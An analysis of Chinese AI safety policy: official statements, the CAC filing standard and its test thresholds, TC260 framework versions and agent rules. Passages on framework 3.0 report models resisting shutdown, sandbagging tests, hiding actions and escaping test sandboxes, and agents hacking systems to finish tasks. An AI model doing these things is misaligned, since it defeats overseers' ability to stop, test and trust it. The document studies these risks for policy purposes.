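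The maturity criterion is harder to defend. CAICT already considers loss of control unlikely for now because the technology is immature, so counting maturity separately lowers the risk's ranking twice for the same reason. The criterion also leaves out how long prevention takes. If researchers need five years to learn how to control a very capable system, an official who waits until the danger is one year away will start four years late. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

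CAICT's researchers agree with the most worried Western scientists about how bad the outcome would be but disagree about when it might happen, and evidence can change their view on timing. CAICT made its ranking before the Hugging Face break-in and before Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington in the spring. By September 2026, TC260 was warning about AI's "recursive self-improvement" in the third edition of its safety framework (quoted by MIRI).

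Attention to misuse was uneven too. CAICT tested how useful code-writing models were for cyberattacks but left out biological and chemical weapons, although its president had called them important. Three days after the report, a government white paper on arms control called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters contained no such warning about AI.

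In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan offered what he called a half-baked theory of why Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists with AI-designed weapons. He suggested that Americans expect attacks from foreign terrorists, whereas Beijing mostly fears the United States. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed. He considers China's leaders unusually inclined to plan for the worst case, and thinks they are calm about these weapons because of their assumptions about what AI adds to existing dangers. A convincing test result could change minds in Beijing quickly if Gewirtz is right, but it would do less if Sheehan is right, because officials would still doubt that anyone wanted to use such a weapon on them.

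Sheehan concluded in May 2026 that safety had "risen much higher on the agenda" but that the government hadn't decided what it thought. People involved in the second edition of the safety framework had told him the same the previous autumn. Mythos made the government's position less clear, as some of his contacts described officials who saw it as another familiar cyber problem, while others described officials who were shaken and wanted to talk.

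The Party's press was similarly divided. Early in 2026 the *People's Daily* (2026) printed an interview with Zeng Yi, a prominent AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. In June, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister publication of *Qiushi*, ran an essay by Yang Jianlei that counted the panic over machines replacing humans among the "fogs" that could lead China into strategic misjudgement. Yang presents AI as a statistical tool with no will of its own. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies also underestimate AI, expecting it to match humans but not to go far beyond them, which would give them little reason to fear for humanity's survival.

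### Sincerity, censorship or diplomacy?

MIRI favours the hopeful interpretation in its memo on Chinese statements, and takes these words as a sign of real willingness to coordinate. It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Ding oversees science policy from the Politburo Standing Committee, so his words carry more weight than those of the scientists MIRI quotes. Arcesati is more cautious, accepting that Xi may be worried about systems that behave unpredictably, but she doesn't think the speech shows that he shares the international safety community's fear of AI with the wrong goals.

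A more suspicious interpretation, that "control" means control by the Party, doesn't explain the November essay. An official who cares only about censorship has no need to write about AI developing its own goals and endangering humanity, and might prefer that others not write about it either. The interpretation does fit the origins of China's AI rules in online censorship, and much of what Chinese companies still have to test for.

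The leadership may also say these things to gain influence abroad, since a country that wants to lead on AI has to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their worries. Lu points out that Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while their own models lagged, and changed their tone as those models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". The timing is also consistent with sincere concern, because a danger becomes more pressing once a country's own companies can cause it.

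The Party press certainly uses safety for political advantage. Zhong Yan blamed the OpenAI incident on lax American policy. A *People's Daily* column of 6 August went on to advertise Chinese models, noting that Hugging Face's engineers had turned to Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after the safeguards on several closed models hindered them. When American warnings implied that China should slow down, Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). It looks rather opportunistic to accept the danger when it embarrasses a rival but reject it when accepting it would require sacrifices.

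Yet if these statements were purely diplomatic, they should be more prominent abroad than at home, and several were for domestic readers. The 2024 decision and the Politburo sessions gave instructions to Chinese officials, and *Qiushi* is mostly for Party members. *Qiushi* published its November essay on the 16th, one of the twice-monthly journal's regular dates, so the fact that Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days later is little evidence that the essay was timed for the meeting.

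These motives can coexist. Xi may dislike an AI that nobody can switch off because, like an independent newspaper, it would be outside his control, and he may also welcome the chance to criticize the United States over the issue.

### What talk is worth

A costly signal is an act that demands so much that someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to do it. Economists and international relations scholars use the idea to judge promises they can't check.

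In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 50 are sincerely worried about AI catastrophe. Making a speech about the danger is easy, so 90% of the sincere governments do it, and so do 60% of the insincere ones. That makes 45 sincere speeches and 30 insincere ones. An observer who hears a speech should therefore raise the chance that the government is sincere from 50% to 60% (45 out of 75).

Now suppose that the governments could do something expensive, such as keeping a profitable model off the market for six months, and that 25 of the 50 sincere ones do it, but only 5 of the 50 insincere ones. An observer who sees a government do it should raise the chance that the government is sincere to 25 out of 30, or 83%. Of the 70 governments that do nothing expensive, 25 are sincere, so an observer who expected such an act and didn't see one should lower the chance to 36%.

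Chinese statements are rarely independent, so even many speeches may be weaker evidence than one act that requires a sacrifice. Five independent statements of this kind would raise the probability that China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously from 50% to about 88%, but repeated statements would raise it less. Xi compared AI to a fine steed in July, and the same comparison appears in the *Qiushi* website's commentary, the *People's Daily* column and the November essay. His call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response goes back to April 2025, and Party writers repeated it almost word for word after July. An observer should count most of this as one statement. The reference to human survival does add some evidence, because Xi hadn't said it in Shanghai.

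A speech by Xi also has more consequences than the example assumes, because officials treat his words as instructions. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects this speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. An insincere leader would hesitate to cause these changes. If only 45% of insincere governments would make such a speech, it raises the chance that the government is sincere to 67% instead of 60%.

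### Which Chinese acts were costly?

China has done several expensive things in AI policy, but most of them have a better explanation than fear of catastrophe.

| Act | Cost to China | Other likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons (2024) | Low, since nobody checks compliance | Diplomacy |
| Making companies test and file models before public launch | High for companies | Political control |
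| Stopping companies from buying Nvidia chips they want | High | Fear of dependence on America |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Moderate, if regulators enforce them | Ordinary cybersecurity and consumer protection |
| Founding WAICO and offering 5,000 training places | Some money | Influence in developing countries |

A policy that slows Chinese AI isn't necessarily evidence of concern about safety. Gewirtz notes that regulators have forbidden Chinese labs to buy foreign chips because they fear giving Washington leverage. This ban probably slows Chinese AI more than any safety rule does, but a government with no concern about safety would have imposed it too. The filing system isn't good evidence of that concern either, because a government that cared only about political control would also have built it.

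The nuclear agreement required little of China, but it is better evidence of concern than that suggests, because Beijing at first gave the subject what Gewirtz calls a "cold shoulder". However, he thinks Chinese officials changed their minds partly because they saw little downside, so they could have agreed without taking the risk seriously. The same doubt applies to the 2026 talks with the United States.

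The guidelines on agents come closest to a measure that imposes costs out of concern about catastrophic risk. They tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, name "operational loss of control" as a danger, and leave the final decision with the user. These demands concern what a system does rather than what it says about politics. Meeting them costs companies money in a product category the government badly wants to grow. But the guidelines are only a policy opinion, and a regulator who had never considered human extinction could have written them to prevent ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a user's files.

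The evidence would be much stronger if the government had stopped a capable Chinese model, or delayed it for months, because of a danger unrelated to politics, but there is no public case of it doing so. During the summer, media reports suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but Arcesati couldn't tell whether the reason was safety or a wish to keep valuable technology at home. In 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend the development of AI systems that threaten human survival. If the leadership adopted his proposal, it would accept in writing that safety could one day come before growth. Zhou acknowledged at the time that China's lawyers did not even agree on the need for a general AI law.

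## Do China's binding rules reach catastrophic risks?

No Chinese law yet lets the government halt AI development because it endangers humanity, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can already keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. It uses this power mostly to control what chatbots say. The rules hardly mention weapons or cyberattacks, and they don't cover most of what a company does before it releases a model, when a loss of control could begin.

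### From application to approval

If a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, the main rule it has to follow is the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Article 17, in the English text of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot surely qualifies, since it can discuss politics with millions of people.

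The company has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and the chatbot itself with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). If it had built an app on someone else's approved model, it could have registered the app with the local office instead.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the 2025 national standard for generative AI, describes the evidence the company should have ready, starting with its training data. The company should sample every source before collecting from it, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It should keep records of these checks, its data licences, and how it trained the people who label the data.

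The company then prepares its tests, which require a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and three sets of questions, updated monthly. At least 2,000 questions are meant to provoke harmful answers, 500 are ones the chatbot should refuse, and another 500 are sensitive questions it should answer. The last set covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Without it, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. The standard sets the number and topics of the questions but doesn't supply the questions themselves.

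| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers |
| Chatbot refuses forbidden questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Chatbot answers permitted questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Companies apply through the local office, and the national CAC completes the filing. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had completed filings for 1,245 services and local offices had registered 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Neither source gives how many applications failed, so the totals show how many companies take part but not how strict the officials are.

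Once the chatbot is public, the company must display the model's name and filing number. The standard requires the company to employ people to monitor the service and to suspend users who keep entering illegal content. The Interim Measures also require it to report users' illegal activities to the authorities and to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

The company has to retest the model after an important upgrade, but the standard allows it to do this in-house. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. Companies update their models much more often than that, so many upgrades probably reach the public without a new official review. An upgrade can increase catastrophic risk by giving a chatbot dangerous skills that it lacked when officials approved it.

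### What the 31 risks leave out

The standard divides its 31 risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Fewest test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, occupation | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
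| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, privacy, reputation | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or critical infrastructure | 40 |

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest risks on it are the promotion of terrorism, harm to national security and danger to people's health. A company could reasonably put questions about nerve gas under any of these, but it doesn't have to. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the topics of the other 870.

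The pass marks also suit harms such as rudeness or bias, where one bad answer in ten does limited damage. But a single complete set of instructions for spreading a pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. A model could fail every question on terrorism and still pass both tests if it passed all the other questions. With the minimum number of terrorism questions, about 25 would appear in the sample of 1,000, and the model would score 97.5%. About 12 would appear in the refusal test, where it would score 96%.

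The CAC would surely reject a chatbot that explained how to make nerve gas, even if it met the pass marks. A model could also meet them while failing every question on subverting the state, and nobody expects a Chinese regulator to accept that. Officials must therefore use more judgement than the pass marks suggest, and they could use it to reject the nerve gas chatbot too.

Some of the standard's technical requirements are relevant to serious accidents and sabotage. Companies must check their models for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and must separate the computers that train a model from those that run it. But the standard does not require companies to find out whether their models can hack into a network, deceive their supervisors or copy themselves to another machine.

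### What the other rules add

The filing system began with the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, these rules also let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid companies from charging customers unfairly different prices based on their habits. The rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), which followed in January 2023, extended the filing duty to companies that only supply the technology to others. This is a useful precedent because the company that builds a dangerous model may not be the one that offers it to the public.

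Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The mandatory standard behind this duty covers both visible labels and hidden data in the file, according to a guide by Tech Jack Solutions. Labels could help a little in a military crisis, for example by exposing a fake video of a missile launch. But anyone who wanted to start a war with such a video would remove the label or use a tool that doesn't add one.

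The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has the highest legal rank of these texts. Its new Article 20, in the chapter on support and promotion, commits the state to improving AI ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article creates no binding duties for developers and doesn't address the use of AI in cyberattacks.

The rules on companion-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". They forbid virtual partners for minors and require providers to intervene when a user is in serious danger, for example of suicide. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in such cases. The final version requires providers only to take "necessary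 intervention measures" and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC was thus willing to regulate a largely non-political harm, but it relaxed a requirement that companies would have struggled to meet.

Courts deal with harm after it happens. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on AI disputes, which guides judges nationwide but creates no new law. Victims must generally prove that the company was at fault, according to *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (Zhao). Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what risks it posed, whether the company could foresee them and what the company did to prevent harm. The court chose this fault standard partly to avoid discouraging innovation. The opinion deals mainly with deepfakes, personal data, price discrimination and self-driving cars, according to *China's Top Court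 Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026).

The Hangzhou Internet Court had already applied a fault-based test in January 2026, when it dismissed a user's claim for damages over a chatbot's wrong answer, according to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG. The chatbot had given the user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong.

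Fault liability could encourage some precautions, because a company that had tested its model for dangerous skills would have a better defence in court. It could also discourage testing, if a company thought a bad result would prove it had foreseen the danger. In either case, liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophe. A hypothetical company worth 10 billion yuan that caused 1 trillion yuan of damage could pay for only 1% of it.

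### Where the duties stop

The largest gaps come from Article 2 of the Interim Measures, which exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

**Internal use** is therefore outside the rule. Suppose the Hangzhou company finishes a much stronger model in March and launches it in September. In between, the model works as an agent on the company's own servers, writing code for its successor. The company doesn't have to file the model or show anyone test results during those six months, so the filing system would do nothing to prevent the model from escaping the company's control before launch.

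The gap for **research and development** has narrowed slightly. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. These measures cover research that the Interim Measures exempt, so they are more relevant to loss of control than most of the better-known rules. However, a developer's own committee can carry out the first review. When the measures appeared, CAICT and another institute were still planning the supporting standards for assessing risks, so it is too early to tell whether a committee would stop a dangerous experiment.

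Article 2 also leaves out **models that the Chinese public can't use**. A company that offered its model only to customers in Brazil would not have to file it, and neither would a power company that used a model only internally. In a *Science* article, legal scholars and industry experts, including one each from DeepSeek and Alibaba, described Chinese regulation as exempting research and the open-sourcing of models. They nevertheless recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

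Even for public services, the filing duty in Article 17 depends on their influence over public opinion rather than on their danger. A website that helped anyone design proteins might help someone make a toxin, but it would have little power to mobilise society, so its owner might not need to file under the article's wording.

Finally, China imposes **no general duty to test for dangerous capabilities**. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped draft the 2025 standard, has said that China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang thinks the system relies mostly on leading researchers to behave ethically and promptly tell the government what it needs to know.

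A determined regulator could still apply the Interim Measures to some catastrophic risks. Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security and says that services must not endanger people's physical well-being. These provisions could plausibly cover a public chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, but they would be much harder to apply to an AI system that acts by itself inside a laboratory.

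### What the CAC punishes

The CAC's 2026 enforcement campaign shows that it can act against thousands of products within a few months. The first phase, from April to early July, focused on missing filings, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The second phase focused on harmful content, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

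| Action | First phase, to early July | Second phase, to early September |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and similar products penalised | Over 14,000, including AI agents | Over 2,400 |
| Open datasets taken down | 9 | None reported |

The CAC published seven kinds of typical cases from the second phase, including vulgar AI remakes of classic novels, invented disaster footage, faked celebrities, disturbing cartoons for children and software that ran fake accounts. Only one kind concerned AI products themselves. It involved chatbot characters that had produced pornography and other material harmful to minors. Companies that refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The CAC did not say how large the fines were.

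None of the seven involved weapons, hacking or an AI system that escaped its operator's control. The closest either report comes to catastrophic misuse is some praise for MiniMax, which had blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. There is no sign in the published record that the CAC has ever penalised a company for failing to control a dangerous capability. However, a campaign against abuses in AI applications would mostly find such abuses, and if officials had privately told a laboratory to delay a dangerous model, they might not have announced it.

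### Does censorship make models safer?

Critics argue that political controls distract companies from safety and lead them to focus on passing tests. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, finds that political requirements increasingly shape how Chinese companies design and run their AI systems. The national standard supports the claim about distraction, because it requires at least 850 of the 2,000 test questions to cover socialist values and discrimination but requires none on biological weapons.

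CAICT's tests give the second claim some support. The think tank found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to trick it. Of the fifteen code-writing models it tested, it rated only four below medium risk. One would expect such results if companies prepared their models for predictable questions and neglected determined attackers.

They don't prove that censorship is to blame, though. Developers in countries without such rules also struggle to stop people from tricking their models. Tests of the same model before and after a company prepares it for filing would be better evidence.

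Content controls also produce tools that can help prevent misuse. A company that can remove forbidden political texts from its training data can use the same methods to remove detailed instructions for growing a pathogen, although it would have to be far stricter than the standard's 5% limit. Developers can also train software that detects disguised questions about Tiananmen to detect disguised questions about nerve gas. When CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, they found sensitive categories in 6% of cases and called this a new kind of content risk. They could have used the same access to look for signs that the model was planning to deceive its users.

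### Could the CAC turn to other dangers?

The optimistic argument starts from these shared tools. The CAC can already delay a launch, and it has provincial offices that handle filings and hundreds of companies used to obeying it. Zhang and colleagues accept that current rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, but argue that China could extend the assessments, monitoring and numerical thresholds to more severe threats. Building a licensing system from nothing would take much longer.

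China can also move quickly. The CAC published draft rules on companion-like AI in December 2025, and the final rules took effect seven months later. If testing showed that chatbots could guide a beginner through making a toxin, TC260 could add a 32nd risk to the list in its standard. Formally revising the standard might be slow, since the current version took about eighteen months to go from public draft to taking effect. But officials could probably require companies to test for the new risk before the revision took effect, because companies need their approval.

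This would do most to prevent misuse through chatbots that Chinese companies run on their own servers, because the provider can block the question, suspend the user and report a suspected crime. It would do much less about dangers that depend on a model's capabilities. The standard's thresholds measure a chatbot's answers, and a model that refuses every question about hacking in a test can still be able to hack. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem too generous when they see the thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set rules based on capability.

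Testing what a model can do requires different skills from judging whether its answers are politically acceptable. British and American testers, for example, gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network and measured how far it got. Officials who have spent years on political review can't easily run such a test, and would need help from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Biological tests would require people who can tell a useful laboratory protocol from one that looks plausible but is wrong. China has such people, but the filing system doesn't currently require their approval.

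Loss of control would be the hardest danger to add to the rules, because the CAC would have to regulate models before their release. It would need to remove the exemption for such models in its own Interim Measures and find a higher legal basis for the new duty. Officials might cite the Cybersecurity Law's new provision on improving risk monitoring and safety oversight, but that provision describes what the state will do, so it is a weak basis for ordering a company to test or stop using a model it has not released.

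## What do the official safety frameworks add, and could they become law?

China's voluntary guidance covers many of the dangers that its binding rules leave out. Since 2024, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with more on loss of control each time. The framework can reduce catastrophic risk only if companies choose to act on it or the government makes parts of it compulsory. So far, the government has done this mainly with the parts about online content.

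### Three versions in three years

The series began with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which the committee wrote partly to promote agreement on AI safety among governments and companies. According to The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

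| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects or additions | Flaws in AI itself and dangers in its use | Effects on jobs and ethics; more on weapons and open models | Agents, robots and cyberattacks run by AI |
| Loss of control | A possible future scenario | Could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence; prevention becomes a principle | Adds reports of models that already resist or evade control |
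| Grading of risks | None | Introduced | Given more weight |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework covered catastrophic risks in more depth than the previous version. TC260 warned that terrorists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and advised developers to keep such material out of their training data. It also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Its advice on open models was much weaker. TC260 worried that criminals would use them to train "malicious models", but proposed only to look more closely at how flaws spread from one model to the next.

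TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress by improving itself. It calls for vigilance about whether AI will develop beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. Less than a year earlier, CAICT had rated loss of control a medium-low priority, partly because the technology was immature.

A box in version 3.0 lists behaviour that the AI industry has reported. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and rewrote or disabled the script that would have shut them down. Some noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated tests and into real outside systems to raise their scores. This probably refers to the Hugging Face break-in. TC260 says such behaviour makes it harder to control or interrupt a system and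 to trust its test results. Unreliable test results are a particular problem for the CAC, because a model that hides its abilities could pass any tests the CAC added to its filing procedure.

Another box deals with cyberattacks that nobody ordered. An agent with network access might break into someone else's computer because that seems the quickest way to finish a legitimate task. TC260 notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own and got past the limits of their test environments.

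The principle of preventing loss of control now calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control. This wording closely follows Xi's. The principle's only example is agents that behave uncontrollably. A separate principle calls for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development".

Version 3.0 grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that the new version puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the level of risk. A small shop's chatbot would presumably need far fewer precautions than an agent that controls a city's water supply. The grade is less clear for a very capable model that only 20 engineers use inside the company that built it, though a loss of control could well begin with such a model. Two of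 the three factors would suggest a low grade, so the result would depend on how much weight the assessor gave to intelligence.

An appendix devoted to agents takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages and sets out a framework for managing their risks. The main text sorts those risks into identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. For example, an attacker could plant a false instruction in an agent's memory, and the agent could act on it weeks later. Most of these are ordinary security problems, but fixing them would also help prevent catastrophes. An agent with narrow permissions can do less damage, whether a criminal has hijacked it or it has gone wrong by itself.

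Version 3.0 is voluntary, like the earlier versions. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Regulators would need better tests to use it this way. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. If those tests are still missing, tests for deception are probably further away.

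### Development as the "first priority"

TC260 introduces the principles of version 3.0 by calling innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). A critic could fairly conclude that China will put growth ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. Xinhua reports that the State Council wants new smart devices and agents to exceed 90% adoption by 2030, which supports this view. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

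Defenders of the framework can point to the rest of the same sentence, which makes preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" and calls for research into agreed guidelines on AI's "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The Party has also called development its "first priority" for decades, so the phrase is weak evidence of how TC260 sees AI in particular.

This defence is convincing for cheap precautions. Testing a model for knowledge of weapons costs little compared with training it, so a government that puts growth first could still require the test. But a developer that held back a leading model for six months could lose a large part of its market. An official deciding on such a delay could cite the framework for either choice, and because the framework is voluntary, it would not oblige the official to choose safety.

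### The opinions on AI agents

In May 2026, the CAC and two other authorities issued joint opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China has systematically treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right. The CAC reasoned that agents have so much autonomy and such broad permissions that they can leak private data, act without authorisation or malfunction, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026).

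Regulators had just dealt with a case of this kind, an open-source agent called OpenClaw that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues write that central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or a company's production data. Regulators acted within weeks and without a new law, although it is easier to restrict software in the state's own offices than in a private laboratory.

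The opinions also promote agents and list 19 uses for them. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) links the opinions to a target of 70% adoption by 2027. According to survey data cited by Xinhua, 40.3% of Chinese companies used agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024. If use keeps growing at that rate, many companies will give agents access to important systems before regulators have worked out the details.

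Two documents have since added some details. On 1 July, TC260 released a practice guideline on how to assess, deploy, run and retire agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. On 6 November, the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents. Xinhua reported that the notice adds a risk assessment to the process for giving these devices access to China's telecom networks. Companies must also have experts assess their plans before upgrading the agents on devices already in use. This is stricter than the standard for chatbots, which lets companies retest their own upgrades.

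The notice gives part of the opinions some force, because a phone without a network permit can't connect to a network and is hard to sell. But it applies only to consumer devices, so it doesn't cover an agent in a data centre that writes code for its own successor.

### What happens in an emergency

In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sorts incidents into four levels of severity and into ten categories, which come from a general standard for cybersecurity incidents. It covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model. Under the guide, providers should prepare plans, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when they find an emergency, and review their response afterwards.

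The levels help a provider judge how serious an incident is. But the guide is voluntary, so even the highest level doesn't by itself require anyone to switch off a model. The steps Zhang and colleagues describe depend more on the phase of the emergency, from prevention to recovery, than on its level.

Chinese planners expect some AI emergencies to be worse than a software fault. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention".

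However, an emergency guide helps most after something has gone wrong. Suppose a company learns from a test that its new model can help a beginner make a virus more contagious. The company might reasonably decide that no incident has occurred, because nobody has attacked anything and no data has leaked, but it would still need to know what to do about the result.

### Requiring frontier safety policies

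Zhang and colleagues want the government to require plans for such results. In a frontier safety policy, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets thresholds, and commits to specific precautions if a model crosses one. For example, a developer could promise to give only approved customers access to any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than one in ten attempts. Making this promise early helps because the developer doesn't yet have a finished product and a launch date to protect.

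The proposal covers catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. Chinese disaster officials already use this threshold, so the proposal can fit AI into the country's existing emergency system. The proposal's four phases come from the Emergency Response Law.

| Phase | Examples of what Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety policies with thresholds; standard tests; a channel between developers and the authorities |
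| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; watching for suspicious queries and for AI that copies itself across data centres |
| Response and rescue | Repairing the flaw; restricting or suspending the model, including inside the company; reporting the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame; revised policies; rehearsals |

Safety policies would mainly help with prevention and monitoring. The paper compares them to building codes that stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes.

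Much of the plan could start without a new law. Companies already need the CAC's approval to launch a chatbot, so the CAC could require a safety policy and results from dangerous capability tests before granting it. These demands could also fit into the 2025 standard for generative AI, which calls for companies to keep certain documents and test for 31 risks. The documents could include the safety policy, and TC260 could add weapons and loss of control to the risks. Under the plan, companies could run tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.

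This is probably the most practical proposal for making Chinese rules address catastrophe, because it uses an approval that companies need. Its main weakness is that the approval comes at launch, so the CAC would see no results while a company was using a new model only internally. The paper also suggests that companies suspend internal access to a critically dangerous model, but the filing system couldn't enforce this if the company never meant to offer that model to the public.

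The thresholds could also cause trouble, because Zhang and colleagues leave open whether companies or regulators should set them. A company could choose thresholds its models are unlikely to cross, while a regulator's thresholds might soon go out of date. Zhang and colleagues accept that tests can miss dangers nobody anticipated and that companies may underreport bad results, but they make a good case against leaving the policies voluntary. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic, which had published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little by stopping if its rivals carry on.

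### How often does guidance become binding?

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn version 2.0 into binding standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance, but the record so far is mixed.

| Idea | Voluntary text | Binding by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Standards plan for framework 1.0 (January 2025) | Yes, since September 2025 |
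| Risk checks on agents | Opinions on agents (May 2026) | Partly, for phones and similar devices |
| Attention to self-copying AI and weapons | Draft security requirements (February 2024) | No |
| Keeping weapons knowledge out of training data | Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No specific rule |

Labelling is the clearest success. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. The labelling standards took effect in September 2025, a year after that version's release.

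According to Zhang and colleagues, the February 2024 draft included an instruction for providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. None of these risks appear in the national standard that followed in April 2025.

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate from. But in both cases where guidance gained some force, it concerned products that ordinary people see or buy, sold by companies that regulators already supervised. Guidance on catastrophic risk often concerns unreleased models, over which no regulator has similar authority.

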